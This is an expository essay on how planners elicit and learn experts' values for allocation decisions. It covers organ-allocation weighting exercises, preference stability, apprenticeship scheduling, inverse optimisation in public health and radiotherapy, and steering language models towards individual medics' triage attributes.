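Proximity's 81% weight comes largely from the range of distances the firm chose. It compared a patient at the donor's hospital with one 4,415 nautical miles away, farther than anyone would normally send a lung. With more realistic distances, proximity still had the largest weight, but it was far below 81%. The surgeon's weights would also depend on the range. If patients differ by up to 20 life-years and 10 years of waiting, each consideration can contribute up to 2 points, so each has a weight of 50%. Adding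 one patient who has waited 30 years would raise the weight on waiting to 75%, even though the surgeon's values haven't changed.

Some participants may also have been thinking of long-term survival, although the exercise asked about the first year. Someone at the committee's meeting suggested this, according to OPTN (2020). The old lung score gave urgency twice the weight of survival, and the committee initially favoured urgency by about three to one, but every group in the community gave survival at least 44% of the combined weight of the two. The score that took effect in 2023 uses five-year survival.

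The committee treated members' first answers as provisional. Staff prepared members to explain the merits of views they disagreed with, then had them repeat the exercise after discussion. The average weight for patients under 18 rose from 26% to 31%, and the average weight for previous donors fell from 9% to 4%. We can't tell from these averages whether the experts had learned something or were just inconsistent.

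The network then considered the consequences of different weights. Valapour and colleagues simulated two years of lung allocation under the old rules and six possible scores. In the simulation, 435 patients died waiting under the old rules. A score that gave equal weight to urgency and survival, with 10% for placement, cut this to 260, and doubling urgency relative to survival cut it to 231. The network adopted the first of these scores, which allowed more deaths on the waiting list than the second but gave more transplants to the patients likely to live longest afterwards. Its weight for survival is almost twice the committee's last answer, so the exercise started the debate about the weights but didn't settle it.

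The kidney exercise had a higher share of professionals, with 65% of its 431 participants working in transplant hospitals (Larkin, 2022, *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Winter 2022 Prioritization Exercise*). Participants gave the highest priority to urgent patients who could no longer have dialysis, and the lowest to patients close to the donor. But several people wrote that lower-quality kidneys should go to someone nearby, because these kidneys tolerate delay badly and distant hospitals often refuse them. A single weight for distance can't express this. Another participant would offer the kidney to a previous donor and then ask whether that person would let a more urgent patient go first, which no set of weights can express.

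The kidney committee later worked with researchers who cut the time to simulate a year of allocation from more than six hours to about 15 seconds. As *Modernizing the Design Process for US Organ Allocation Policy* describes, members could then search thousands of policies for one with results they liked, instead of having to name the right weights in advance.

No kidney score had taken effect by July 2025, when the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees the network, paused all new work on continuous distribution. HRSA said in *Modernization in Action* (2025) that the network first had to deal with organs going to patients out of the official order. Lynch (2025), in *HRSA Feedback Regarding Potential Implications of Analytic Choices for OPTN AOOS Datasets*, gave limited funding as the main reason for the pause and asked for a plan to fix this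 problem for lungs before work resumed. In August 2026 the network's board was still preparing a policy on out-of-order offers for public comment.

The lung score is still in use, with different weights. After HRSA found that out-of-order allocation rose once the score was introduced, the board voted 30 to 2 in November 2025 to raise the weight for placement from 10% to 15% as an emergency measure. OPTN (2025) records that the lung committee was unanimously uncomfortable with any change, partly because the problem was already shrinking. The committee still voted 9 to 0, with three abstentions, that this increase was the most responsible option if the board insisted on acting. The change took effect in May 2026 and will lapse after a year unless the board adopts or replaces it. Lung programme directors from California and Washington have asked the network to suspend it, but HRSA expects it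 to shorten journeys and make hospitals more likely to follow the official order.

### The same patients, ten times

All of these methods assume that people have fairly stable weights. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested this with members of the public, 30 in one study and 82 in another. Each person took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In each session, they saw 60 pairs of kidney patients and chose one patient from each pair. Six of the pairs came up repeatedly, with the patients and their details in a different order.

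One pair in the second study split the participants almost evenly. The first patient would gain 10 years of life, had waited 5 years, had an elderly dependant and was underweight. The second would gain 20 years, had waited 3, had no dependants and was obese. The first patient was favoured in 53% of answers. Yet each person gave their more frequent answer 86% of the time on average, so answers varied much more between people than within each person's own responses.

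Across both studies, participants departed from their usual choice in about 10–18% of answers to the controversial pairs. In the second study, they did so in no more than 1% of answers to the easy pairs. A person's answers would differ between two surveys more often than these percentages suggest. Someone who picks the same patient 86% of the time will give different answers to two showings of the pair about 24% of the time.

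The logistic model predicts some of this variation, since choices should be less consistent when two scores are close, and answers did vary more on pairs that people found difficult. But separate models fitted to each person's sessions made significantly different predictions, so some people may have been using different weights on different days. Misclicks can't account for much of the variation, because participants in the second study had to confirm each choice and went back less than 2% of the time.

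Keswani and colleagues' interviews suggest possible reasons for these changes. Some participants assigned points for each favourable feature, while others ignored most features to make the choice manageable. Their methods could also vary when a case seemed hard. Four of the 20 changed their opinions as they talked. Six were unsure of their judgements, and some said that more information about the patients might change their minds.

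Changing one's mind can be a good sign. In May 2026 an employee of a transplant network member institution sent HRSA a comment criticising the new lung weights. Two weeks later, after reading what others had written, he sent another that largely supported the weights. A researcher who had surveyed him twice would have recorded his views as unstable, and a planner trained on both comments would have learned a compromise he never held.

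Transplant surgeons may choose more consistently than the public, because they have faced such conflicts before and may have settled on priorities. They may also know things about obesity or dialysis that make a hard case easy. But neither kidney study tested whether surgeons are more consistent, and the lung committee's shifting averages are a reason not to assume so.

### When people would rather flip a coin

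A surgeon who has to choose between two patients may have no preference. McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision Modeling*, gave 15 pairs of kidney patients to two groups of online participants. The 60 people in the first group had to choose a patient, while the 62 in the second could also choose to flip a coin. The second group chose the coin flip in 30% of their answers.

Ignoring the coin flips, or counting each one as half a vote for each patient, did not give the same result as making everyone choose. Either method would have worked if, as researchers often assume, people were undecided only when two options were about equally good. In the group that had to choose, 83% of votes went to the more popular patient in each pair. In the group that could choose a coin flip instead, the figure was 89% with the flips ignored and 77% with them split. If the two groups were otherwise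 alike, the people who chose the coin would have favoured the more popular patient about seven times in ten when made to choose.

McElfresh and colleagues model several possible reasons for indecision. A surgeon might flip a coin between patients A and B because their scores, 2.6 and 2.4, are close, or because both have such strong claims that she can't bear to refuse either. Or she might feel torn because A would gain more life but B has waited longer, in which case she would choose readily if one patient were better in both respects.

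How a planner should break a tie between two cases depends on why the surgeon hesitates. If the cases score about the same, the planner can let cost or distance decide. If she is torn between two strong claims, she may want a lottery or a committee to decide, and might be appalled if the planner used travel cost instead.

### Repeating questions and combining judges

The simplest remedy for unstable answers is to ask the same question again. If an expert gives their usual answer 86% of the time, and the answers are independent, the majority of three answers will match it about 95% of the time. Researchers can save the repeats for close calls, where they help most. When an expert's answer changes, researchers should also ask whether the expert now sees the case differently, because a majority vote would still count the abandoned opinion.

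Fitting a model removes some of the noise, as it did for Goldberg's psychologists. To allow for more than random error, the model can include thresholds or weights that drift between sessions. More flexible models need more answers, though, and an expert may not have time to give them.

An "I can't choose" option is easy to add, and it would be more useful if researchers asked experts why they picked it. Some experts might overuse it to avoid unpleasant decisions. Researchers could have half of the experts choose without it, as McElfresh and colleagues did, to see how undecided experts tend to choose when they have to.

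Combining several surgeons' choices averages out their individual errors but doesn't resolve real disagreement. If half the surgeons care only about life-years and the other half only about waiting time, the average weights match none of them. A planner could instead model each surgeon separately and decide each case by a majority vote of the models. This would preserve any surgeon's five-year rule, but surgeons in the minority might be outvoted on every case.

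Whoever combines the answers must also decide how much each group counts. The community weights for lungs in the table give six groups equal influence, so the answers of about eight tissue-matching laboratory staff count as much as those of about 86 transplant hospital professionals. Another of the six groups, about 18 staff of organ procurement organisations, who recover organs and arrange their delivery, ranked previous living donors first, while every other group ranked them last or second to last.

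## Learning from the allocations experts actually make

Surveys about invented patients take up experts' time, and an expert may choose differently when the patient is real. A charge nurse makes real choices throughout every shift, and the recorded ones can serve as demonstrations. But researchers don't control the facts of these cases. They have to learn from the record, which may leave out what the nurse acted on.

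### The policy, the objective and the constraints

Suppose last month's records show a charge nurse assigning patients in fast labour to her most experienced staff. A program could learn a policy that copies this habit. It could instead infer how much she values experience against an even workload, and use those weights as the objective for its own plans. Or it could infer a constraint, that the ward doesn't let new nurses take these patients. Any of the three might fit the records.

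Learning the policy directly is called imitation. The program looks for the policy whose actions differ least from the expert's:

$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\min_{\pi} \sum_{(s,a)} \ell\big(\pi(s),\, a\big)$$

The sum runs over the demonstrations, and $\ell$ is the penalty for a mismatch, such as 1 for a wrong action and 0 for a right one. Imitation requires only a description of each situation and the action the expert took, not information about the expert's goals or what happened next.

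Inverse reinforcement learning looks for the objective behind a sequence of decisions. It gives each situation a reward $R(s)$ and assumes that the expert's policy makes the expected total as large as possible:

$$V^{\pi}(s_0) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} R(s_t)\Big]$$

The discount $\gamma$, usually just below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses known rewards to find a policy, while inverse reinforcement learning uses the expert's actions to find rewards that would make those actions the best available. Besides demonstrations, the inverse method needs a model of how likely each situation is to follow from each action. For example, a nurse who keeps a room empty looks wasteful unless the model shows that another patient will probably arrive soon.

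Inverse optimisation applies the same idea to a whole plan. The ordinary problem is:

$$\min_{x}\ f(x, \theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x \in X(\theta)$$

Here $x$ is a plan, $X$ is the set of permitted plans, and $f$ is a quantity to minimise, such as cost or harm. The unknown numbers, such as the weights, make up $\theta$. Given the expert's plan $\hat{x}$, the inverse problem is to find a $\theta$ that makes $\hat{x}$ a solution. This requires knowing both $\hat{x}$ and what other plans the expert could have made. Several values of $\theta$ usually fit. *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization* (2025) treats inverse reinforcement learning as a case of inverse optimisation and uses prior beliefs to help choose between values of $\theta$.

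In constraint learning, the unknowns are the limits. If researchers already know the objective $f$, they look for a set $X$ such that:

$$\hat{x} \in X \quad \text{and} \quad f(x) \ge f(\hat{x}) \ \text{ for every } x \in X$$

If the expert chose the best plan allowed, any plan that would have scored better must have been off limits. For example, if a charge nurse leaves a free room empty while patients wait, there may be a rule against using that room. This inference depends on the objective used to score the plans. A program that counts only waiting time would wrongly infer a rule against the room if the nurse merely disliked putting patients far from the desk.

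### Turning one choice into many comparisons

The program that learned from the Boston labour ward's nurses uses an imitation method introduced in *Apprenticeship Scheduling* (Gombolay, Jensen and colleagues, 2016). The method, which borrows from techniques for ranking web pages, treats each decision as a set of pairwise comparisons, without asking the expert to make them.

Suppose a woman arrives in labour and three nurses could take her. Ana has one patient and eight years' experience, Bea has no patients and one year's experience, and Cara has one patient and three years' experience. The charge nurse picks Ana. The program subtracts the features of each nurse she passed over from Ana's and labels the result 1, then does the subtraction the other way round and labels it 0:

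| Comparison | Patients | Years | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana minus Bea | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| Ana minus Cara | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Bea minus Ana | −1 | −7 | 0 |
| Cara minus Ana | 0 | −5 | 0 |

There is no comparison of Bea with Cara, because the choice of Ana doesn't reveal who would have come second.

Facts about the whole ward, such as the share of nurses who are idle, would cancel out in the subtraction, so the program adds them to each row unchanged. This lets it learn, for example, that experience matters more on a busy night. Each row is $[\xi,\ \gamma_i - \gamma_j]$, where $\xi$ is the state of the ward and $\gamma_i$ and $\gamma_j$ now stand for the features of two options.

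A classifier trained on these rows estimates $f(i,j)$, the probability that the expert would choose option $i$ over option $j$. In a new case, the program adds up each option's probabilities and picks the highest total:

$$\hat{\imath} = \arg\max_{i} \sum_{j \ne i} f(i,j)$$

On another night the candidates might be Dina, Eve and Fay, with these probabilities:

| | Over Dina | Over Eve | Over Fay | Total |
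|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dina | – | .60 | .55 | 1.15 |
| Eve | .40 | – | .90 | 1.30 |
| Fay | .45 | .10 | – | .55 |

The program recommends Eve, even though the classifier predicts that the charge nurse would probably choose Dina over both Eve and Fay. Eve has the highest total only because she beats Fay by so much. Gombolay and colleagues acknowledge this anomaly, and another in which the classifier ranks one option above a second, the second above a third, and the third above the first. They sketch a way to rule out both during training.

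A second classifier then predicts whether the expert would make the top-ranked assignment now or wait. Because the program compares only two options at a time, it can learn from a ward with 10 nurses and make recommendations for one with 12.

The method treats every option the expert didn't take as one she rejected. But Klein's fire officers compared options at fewer than one in eight decision points, so the charge nurse may never have considered Cara. The experts also have to name the relevant features in advance, so the program can't learn that experience matters if nobody lists it.

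### An invented expert and a missile game

For their first test, Gombolay and colleagues wrote a program to stand in for the expert. It scheduled 20 tasks for two workers and switched between three rules. When the workers were slow, it chose tasks mainly by distance. When they competed for equipment, it prioritized tasks that would relieve the bottleneck. Otherwise, it chose the task with the earliest deadline.

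The apprentice picked the correct action up to 95% of the time after learning from as few as 15 of these schedules. It still averaged at least 90% when the invented expert got one decision in five wrong. With only five of these flawed schedules, it identified the right task 82% of the time.

The mistakes were random, with every wrong task equally likely. Gombolay and colleagues consider this a harsh test, since a person who slips is more likely to pick the second-best task than a random one. But random mistakes largely cancel out, and the test left out consistent bias, which the apprentice would have learned. The invented expert also followed rules the researchers had written, using features they then gave to the apprentice, so the test couldn't show whether the method recovers tacit knowledge.

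The second test used human players of Strike Group Defender, a training game in which they protect a ship by launching decoys that draw missiles away. Players gain 10,000 points for each missile they neutralise, lose 5,000 for each hit and lose points for every decoy they launch. The 35 players ranged from people with general knowledge of the problem to professionals in missile defence.

The researchers took 16 scenarios in which at least one player had stopped every missile. For each scenario, they trained the apprentice on one successful game from each of the other 15. It scored 87,540 on average, compared with 74,728 for the human players, and beat the players' average in 12 of the 16 scenarios. (The reported significance level of .011 matches 13 wins. For 12 it should be about .04, which still passes the usual threshold.)

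The apprentice learned from games that players had won, but it was compared with everyone who had played the scenario, including those who lost. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the apprentice was better than the experts it copied. It may only have come closer to their level than the average player did.

### Good and bad advice on the labour ward

A labour ward has no score for judging decisions, so the researchers asked whether staff would take the apprentice's advice. Seven charge nurses first ran a simulated ward for a total of two and a half hours, which covered 60 simulated hours and produced more than 3,000 decisions for training.

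In the largest published version of the experiment, Gombolay and colleagues had 24 other doctors and nurses run the ward for four ten-minute sessions. The program suggested which nurse should care for a patient and which room to use. A small humanoid robot gave the advice in two sessions and a computer gave it in the other two. Each gave good advice in one session and deliberately poor advice in the other, when the program recommended the option it ranked last.

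| | Robot | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| Good advice accepted | 90.4% | 86.7% |
| Poor advice rejected | 87.3% | 90.2% |

The figures were similar in an analysis of 15 nurses, who accepted 88.4% of good advice and rejected 88.2% of poor advice. In 2016, Conner-Simons reported 90% for both from an earlier version of the experiment with 17 participants.

The participants clearly didn't accept everything. But some of the poor advice was impossible to follow, such as putting a patient in an occupied room, and a nurse needs no special expertise to reject that. Other poor advice was possible but odd, such as sending a patient who had just had surgery to triage. The published rejection rates combine both kinds. Asking staff to pick between the program's first and third choices would have been a harder test, and closer to the decisions that make a charge nurse's job difficult.

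Gombolay and colleagues say that a high acceptance rate doesn't prove that the advice is good, and they also had obstetric staff review the policy. Their data contain a sign of misplaced trust. Participants accepted 6.7% of the computer's poor advice in the second session, after a first session of poor advice, but 17.6% in the third session, after two sessions of good advice. With the robot, the corresponding rise was smaller and not statistically significant.

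Staff rejected some of the "good" advice because the program sometimes sent heart patients to rooms without cardiac monitoring equipment. Only one room on the ward had it, which the researchers didn't know until nurses saw a bad recommendation and explained the problem. This was relational tacit knowledge in Collins's sense, and two years of shadowing had not revealed it.

The program also learned a single policy from seven nurses, although Shah had noticed how differently charge nurses work. *Interpretable and Personalized Apprenticeship Scheduling* (2019), a follow-up, also gives the classifier a short list of numbers representing the person making the decision. The classifier can then predict that two nurses would make different decisions about the same patient, but a hospital would still have to decide which nurse to copy.

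### Whose plan does the optimiser produce?

Gombolay and colleagues then used the apprentice to help a conventional solver. In their system, COVAS, the apprentice drafts a complete schedule, and the system checks each step against some of the constraints before passing the draft to the solver as a starting point. The solver searches for the best schedule by dividing all schedules into groups and discarding any group that can't contain a better one than the best found so far. Gombolay and colleagues explain that a good first draft lets the solver discard more groups early.

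In the missile game, this cut the average time to find the optimal plan by a factor of 6.7. The researchers also trained the apprentice on a scenario with 10 missiles and tested it on larger ones. The solver was 4.6 times faster with 10 missiles, 7.9 times faster with 15 and 9.5 times faster with 20.

"Optimal" here refers to an objective that the researchers wrote themselves:

$$\text{minimise} \quad w_1 K - w_2 T - w_3 D$$

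Here $K$ is the cost of the decoys used, $T$ is the time that missiles spend chasing decoys, and $D$ is the number of missiles diverted from the ship. The researchers set the three weights in advance, so none of this came from the demonstrations. If the solver runs to the end, it would reach an equally good plan without the demonstrations, but it would take longer.

The experts can still influence the result if several plans tie, or if somebody stops the search early and uses a plan close to the draft. Otherwise they only make the search faster. In a separate analysis with the invented expert, Gombolay and colleagues found that the solver's running time depended mainly on how well the draft scored on the written objective, and less on how many mistakes the apprentice had made. An equally high-scoring draft from any other source would presumably have helped as much.

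This may be acceptable in missile defence, where captains and engineers agree that the objective is to keep the ship afloat. On the labour ward, the researchers had no objective to give the solver, which was one reason they learned from the nurses. If an engineer invented an objective, the solver would follow it wherever it differed from the nurses' judgement, however accurately the apprentice had copied them.

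### Phone calls to mothers in Mumbai

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to learn the objective itself from the experts. *IRL for Restless Multi-Armed Bandits with Applications in Maternal and Child Health* (Jain, Varakantham and colleagues, 2024) applied it to a programme run by Armman, an Indian nonprofit. Armman sends pregnant women and new mothers a weekly recorded message with health advice. Many stop listening, so staff phone some of the women to encourage them to continue. In the paper's data, from Mumbai in 2021, there were 71 calls a week for 2,127 eligible women.

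Armman's existing planner gave a reward of 1 for each woman who had listened that week and 0 for each who hadn't. It ranked the women by the Whittle index, which takes account of how likely a call is to change a woman's behaviour. A woman's index is the hypothetical subsidy for each week she isn't called that would make calling and not calling her equally good. The planner selected the 71 women with the highest indices for calls.

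Staff noticed that, under these rewards, the planner gave similar priority to women at very different levels of risk, although those at low risk usually had other sources of help. Armman scores risk from 0 to 3, with one point each for low education, low income and not owning a phone. But staff had other concerns besides risk, and the researchers found no clear way to write rewards by hand that covered them all.

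No manager could demonstrate the right 71 calls out of 2,127 women for ten weeks, either. Jain and colleagues instead let a manager give a general instruction, such as moving calls from risk groups 0 and 1 to groups 2 and 3. A program rewrites the past record to match, choosing at random which women in each group lose or gain a call. The learning algorithm then looks for rewards that make the rewritten record as probable as possible:

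$$\tilde{R} = \arg\max_{R} \sum_{\tau} \sum_{h} \sum_{i} \log P\big(a^{\tau}_{h,i} \mid s^{\tau}_h,\, \pi_R\big)$$

Here $\pi_R$ is the policy that follows from the rewards $R$, and $a^{\tau}_{h,i}$ records whether woman $i$ got a call in week $h$ of the rewritten record $\tau$. Every woman can have her own rewards. A computer fills in the "expert demonstrations" from the managers' stated wishes, so they can't contain any judgement that the managers couldn't put into words.

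In simulations of the next ten weeks, the learned rewards shifted calls towards women at higher risk. A simple set of handwritten rewards did the same but left 388 of the 597 high-risk women with no chance of a call, compared with 7 under the learned rewards. This difference is probably due in part to the random rewriting, which is designed to spread calls around a group.

Most instructions had little effect on how much the women listened. When a manager limited the shift towards high-risk women to 30 calls a week, those women got 18% more calls but listened only 0.3% more. The exception was an instruction to favour women for whom a call made the most difference, which raised their listening by 11%.

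Another simulation shows how learning an objective can differ from copying behaviour. The manager wanted to call women who had heard at most one of the last three messages, as long as it wasn't the latest, and to stop calling everybody else. With the learned rewards, the planner called more of these women. But it also made more calls to women who had heard two messages and then missed the latest, a group the manager had said to move calls away from. Jain and colleagues think this is because one more missed message would put these women in a state the manager wanted to avoid. A program that only imitated the rewritten record would have called them less. The planner's choice may be better than the manager's instruction, or she might reject it. In the researchers' design, she would see a simulation of the results and could revise her instruction before any calls changed.

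The method also depends on knowing how women respond to calls. At 71 calls a week, at least two-thirds of the women in the data got none in ten weeks, so the researchers had to pool data from women with similar listening patterns. *Efficient Public Health Intervention Planning Using Decomposition-Based Decision-Focused Learning* (2024), which also studies Armman's calls, says that data on the calls' effects are especially scarce. If the model overestimates how much a call helps some women, the learned rewards may compensate by understating those women's importance to the manager.

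When the researchers generated the rewards themselves, and so knew the correct policy, their algorithm came close to it with 200 people and only three records. They had not yet used it to decide real calls.

### Working back from a radiotherapy plan

Radiotherapy planners divide radiation between the tissues of a single patient, so their problem isn't allocation in quite the same sense. But it is a good test of inverse optimisation, because the trade-offs are explicit and the hospital keeps the finished plans. A planner wants a high dose in the tumour and low doses in the organs around it. The objective is a weighted sum:

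$$f(x) = \sum_{k} \theta_k f_k(x)$$

Each $f_k$ measures one way in which a plan falls short, such as too much radiation in the bladder. There may be dozens of these measures. According to *Inverse Optimization* (2021), a survey of the field, planners traditionally pick the weights by hand, compute a plan, and adjust the weights if they don't like it. Inverse optimisation instead estimates the weights from earlier patients' plans.

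Suppose there are three possible plans for a patient, and lower scores are better:

| Plan | Tumour shortfall | Bladder dose |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 6 |
| B | 4 | 3 |
| C | 7 | 2 |

The hospital chose B. Let the tumour have weight $\theta$ and the bladder $1-\theta$. B beats A only if $\theta$ is below .6, and beats C only if $\theta$ is above .25, so the choice implies that $\theta$ is between .25 and .6. Plans for other patients would narrow this range, provided the planners used the same weights.

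But suppose the hospital had chosen a fourth plan, with scores of 5 and 4. B is better on both scores, so no weights would make this plan the best choice. Real plans are often like this, because planners stop adjusting when a plan is good enough. *Trade-off preservation in inverse multi-objective convex optimization* (2017) therefore looked for weights that reproduced past prostate cancer plans as closely as possible. The test was retrospective, so it can show that the weights recreate a hospital's past plans, but not that patients would do better.

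Researchers must also decide which objectives to include in the sum. *Inverse Optimization* (2015) introduced a measure of how well a set of objectives accounts for a plan, and tried it on a real treatment, starting with a few objectives and adding more, up to 18. This helps researchers find an objective they left out, like the cardiac monitors on the labour ward. But a good fit doesn't prove that the planner had those objectives in mind.

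### Rules, strong preferences and recent work

A radiotherapy record often can't show whether a planner treated something as an objective or a constraint. If every past plan kept the bladder below a certain dose, the hospital may have had a firm limit, or its planners may have given protecting the bladder a high priority. The difference appears only when a patient can't get enough radiation to the tumour without exceeding that dose.

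Rejected plans would help show which limits experts apply, since an otherwise excellent plan that was rejected points to a limit it crossed, but hospitals' archives mostly hold the plans they used. *Expert-Guided Inverse Optimization for Convex Constraint Inference* (2022) points out that earlier radiotherapy studies learned only from accepted plans, whether or not those plans met the clinical guidelines. A program trained that way could learn a hospital's exceptions as its normal standards.

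*Inverse Optimization via Learning Feasible Regions* (2025) makes the learning of limits more general by learning both the objective and the constraints from decisions. It also mentions a successful use of inverse optimisation to reproduce drivers' preferences from a large set of Amazon delivery routes. Drivers are a promising source of tacit knowledge because they often leave the shortest route for reasons that maps don't show. *Uncovering expert objectives in production planning via inverse optimization* (August 2026) applied inverse optimisation to production planners in an industrial case study. Both applications are closer to allocation than radiotherapy is, but neither involves choosing between patients.

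In radiotherapy, people still make many of these choices before the optimiser runs. *Comparing local and global optimization reveals untapped hybrid potentials* (October 2026) adds machine-learning predictions of side effects to the planning problem. Clinical strategy determines whether each criterion becomes an objective or a strict limit, and planning priorities determine how the objectives combine. With a better prediction of bladder damage, the planner knows more about what a dose will do, but she still has to decide how much damage to accept for a better chance of controlling the tumour.

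## Fitting a language model to a particular expert's values

Two combat medics can agree about how badly each casualty is hurt and still disagree about whom to treat first. A planner trained on both medics' decisions may learn a compromise that neither would choose. Some researchers therefore measure how one medic decides, then steer a language model towards the same tendencies.

DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, funds this work through its In the Moment programme. The programme's call for proposals set out separate areas for characterising decision-makers, building algorithms that match them, and evaluating the results. The programme began with military triage, where experts often disagree and there may be no single right answer.

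### Choosing the attributes

A decision-maker attribute is a measurable tendency in how someone decides, such as risk aversion. Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, chose six attributes from earlier research and from interviews with triage experts. Cognitive scientists then wrote 62 scenarios to test them:

| Attribute | Someone who scores high tends to | Scenarios |
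|---|---|---|
| Protocol focus | Follow the rules even when an exception looks sensible | 3 |
| Fairness | Treat patients alike, whoever they are and whatever they have done | 6 |
| Risk aversion | Accept a somewhat worse expected result if it is more predictable | 8 |
| Continuing care | Stay with the current patient instead of switching to a new one | 12 |
| Moral desert | Favour patients who behaved well or weren't to blame for their injuries | 12 |
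| Utilitarianism | Try to save the most people | 21 |

The researcher who wrote each scenario decided which attribute each choice reveals, and at least one other researcher reviewed the labels. In one scenario, an ambulance crew has just loaded a wounded man when they learn that he is an armed robber. The shop clerk he shot is in equally serious condition, and the ambulance has room for only one patient. The dataset labels keeping the robber as high in continuing care and swapping him for the clerk as low. But a medic might swap them because of moral desert, thinking that the clerk deserves help more. Her single choice can't show which attribute was behind it.

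Later studies used different attributes. Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, began with willingness to deny care, concern for patients' quality of life, and priority for the mission. After trying three others, they concentrated on two: saving as many lives as possible, and favouring patients who are likely to function well afterwards. McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, a set of slides by the programme's evaluators, use four:

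- *Merit focus* is giving priority according to patients' moral responsibility for the situation.
- *Affiliation focus* is favouring patients with closer ties to one's own military unit.
- *Personal safety* is putting one's own safety first when there is danger.
- *Search or stay* is looking for more casualties instead of treating those already found.

Researchers can reasonably change the attributes they use as they learn more, but the changes suggest that nobody has a settled list of the values that matter in triage.

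### From answers to an alignment score

To measure an attribute, Cohn and colleagues gave people personality tests and short triage problems. A typical problem has two casualties and five possible actions. Some actions favour the patient more likely to survive, and others favour the one in more critical condition. Each answer gets a score on the attribute.

The researchers could have averaged these scores, but they found that a single number worked badly as a target. Even when they designed an AI's decisions to match a target perfectly, its alignment scores were typically only between .3 and .5 out of 1. They switched to comparing whole distributions. If $P$ is the distribution of the medic's scores and $Q$ is the AI's, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them is:

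$$\text{JSD}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x P(x)\log_2\frac{P(x)}{M(x)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_x Q(x)\log_2\frac{Q(x)}{M(x)}, \qquad M = \frac{P+Q}{2}$$

It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap, so subtracting it from 1 gives a score where 1 is a perfect match.

Suppose each problem has only two options, and the medic picks the more survivable casualty in 8 cases out of 10. An AI that does so in 6 cases scores about .97. An AI that does so in only 2 cases still scores about .72, although its preferences are nearly the reverse of hers.

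A high score also doesn't guarantee that the AI and the medic agree about any particular patient. If she favours the more survivable casualty in five cases out of ten and the AI does so in the other five, their distributions are identical, so the AI gets a perfect score despite disagreeing with her in every case.

Another weakness is the small number of answers behind each profile. Cohn and colleagues estimated that an accurate profile takes 30 to 50 problems per person for each scenario, but they used about 12 per attribute in one study and six per scenario in the next. They smoothed the few answers into a curve, which makes the distributions easier to compare but adds no information about the medic. People also answer the same question differently on different days, so six answers may depend as much on the day as on the person.

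The researchers later developed a better scoring method. A larger group of people answered both simple trade-off questions and realistic triage problems. The researchers used these answers to estimate how likely someone with a given level of an attribute is to make each choice in each problem. They could then infer a new person's level from a few choices, taking into account which problems the choices came from.

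### Steering the model

The simplest way to steer a model is to describe the attribute in its instructions. *ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a car has hit a thief and a person who tried to stop him. With ordinary triage instructions, the model treated the thief first because his injuries were more serious. When the instructions strongly emphasized moral deservingness, it treated the other person first, on the grounds that he had more "moral merit".

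Such prompts often fail. Ravichandran and colleagues counted a choice as correct if it matched the level of the attribute they had asked for, high or low. An unsteered model gives the same answer whichever level is the target, so it scores about 50%. With prompts, four models averaged between 66% and 75%. Hu and colleagues had earlier reached 83% for high targets and 86% for low ones with Llama 2, a 2023 model, by prompting it ten times and combining the answers as votes. Five prompts asked for the target level and five for its opposite, and each answer to an opposite prompt counted as a vote against the option it chose.

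Newer models would probably follow these instructions more reliably. But the percentages measure agreement with labels the scenario writers chose, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model decides the way a real medic would.

Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Pluralism*, don't let the model make the decision at all. It only scores how strongly each option expresses each attribute, from 0 to 1, using five similar cases with known scores as worked examples. A formula then picks the option closest to the target profile:

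$$\hat{o} = \arg\min_{o} \sqrt{\sum_k (s_{o,k} - t_k)^2}$$

Here $s_{o,k}$ is the score of option $o$ on attribute $k$, and $t_k$ is the level of that attribute in the profile. Adams and colleagues call this comparative regression, because the model predicts the scores of all the options together.

To see how two profiles can lead to different decisions, suppose the thief belongs to the medic's own unit. The model's scores and two medics' profiles might be:

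| | Merit focus | Affiliation focus |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the thief first | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Treat the other person first | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Medic A's profile | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Medic B's profile | 0.8 | 0.4 |

For Medic A, the distance to treating the thief first is $\sqrt{0.2^2 + 0.3^2} = 0.36$ and the distance to treating the other person first is 0.72, so an AI with her profile starts with the thief. For Medic B, the distances are 0.86 and 0.22, so an AI with his profile starts with the person who tried to stop the thief.

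This calculation leaves out the thief's worse injuries. Medic A doesn't care much about merit, and she may want to treat the thief first simply because he is more badly hurt. If the other person were more badly hurt, she might start with them. The AI would switch only if the change in injuries altered the model's scores enough, because a low target for merit makes it look for an option that scores low on merit. It can't represent a medic who just ignores merit. Adams and colleagues suggest giving attributes different weights in future versions, which would help. In *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, Kitware, which employs Adams and Hu, says its newer algorithms also predict which attributes are relevant to a case.

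Adams and colleagues tested the method on moral questions from Reddit and on ratings of chatbot answers, but not on triage. On the chatbot answers, where guessing would be right half the time, a small Llama model was right 59% of the time with regression and 52% with prompts. A much larger one was right 68% of the time with regression and 57% with prompts. On the moral questions, regression was only three or four percentage points better than prompts with either model.

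Regression also has practical advantages. The models tended to choose options that score high on attributes such as care or helpfulness, even when prompted to do the opposite, and using a formula to make the choice reduced this bias. A medic can inspect the scores behind a decision. Once the model has scored the options, the formula can also apply another medic's profile without running the model again.

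### Training on people's choices

Unlike prompts and formulas, fine-tuning changes the model itself, here through further training on recorded choices. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) first tested how models choose between kidney patients without fine-tuning, then tried fine-tuning. The study used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, three Gemini models (1.5 Pro, 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Pro), DeepSeek-V3 and R1, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3. All were released in 2024 or the first half of 2025, and their developers have since released more capable models, so the results may not hold for current ones.

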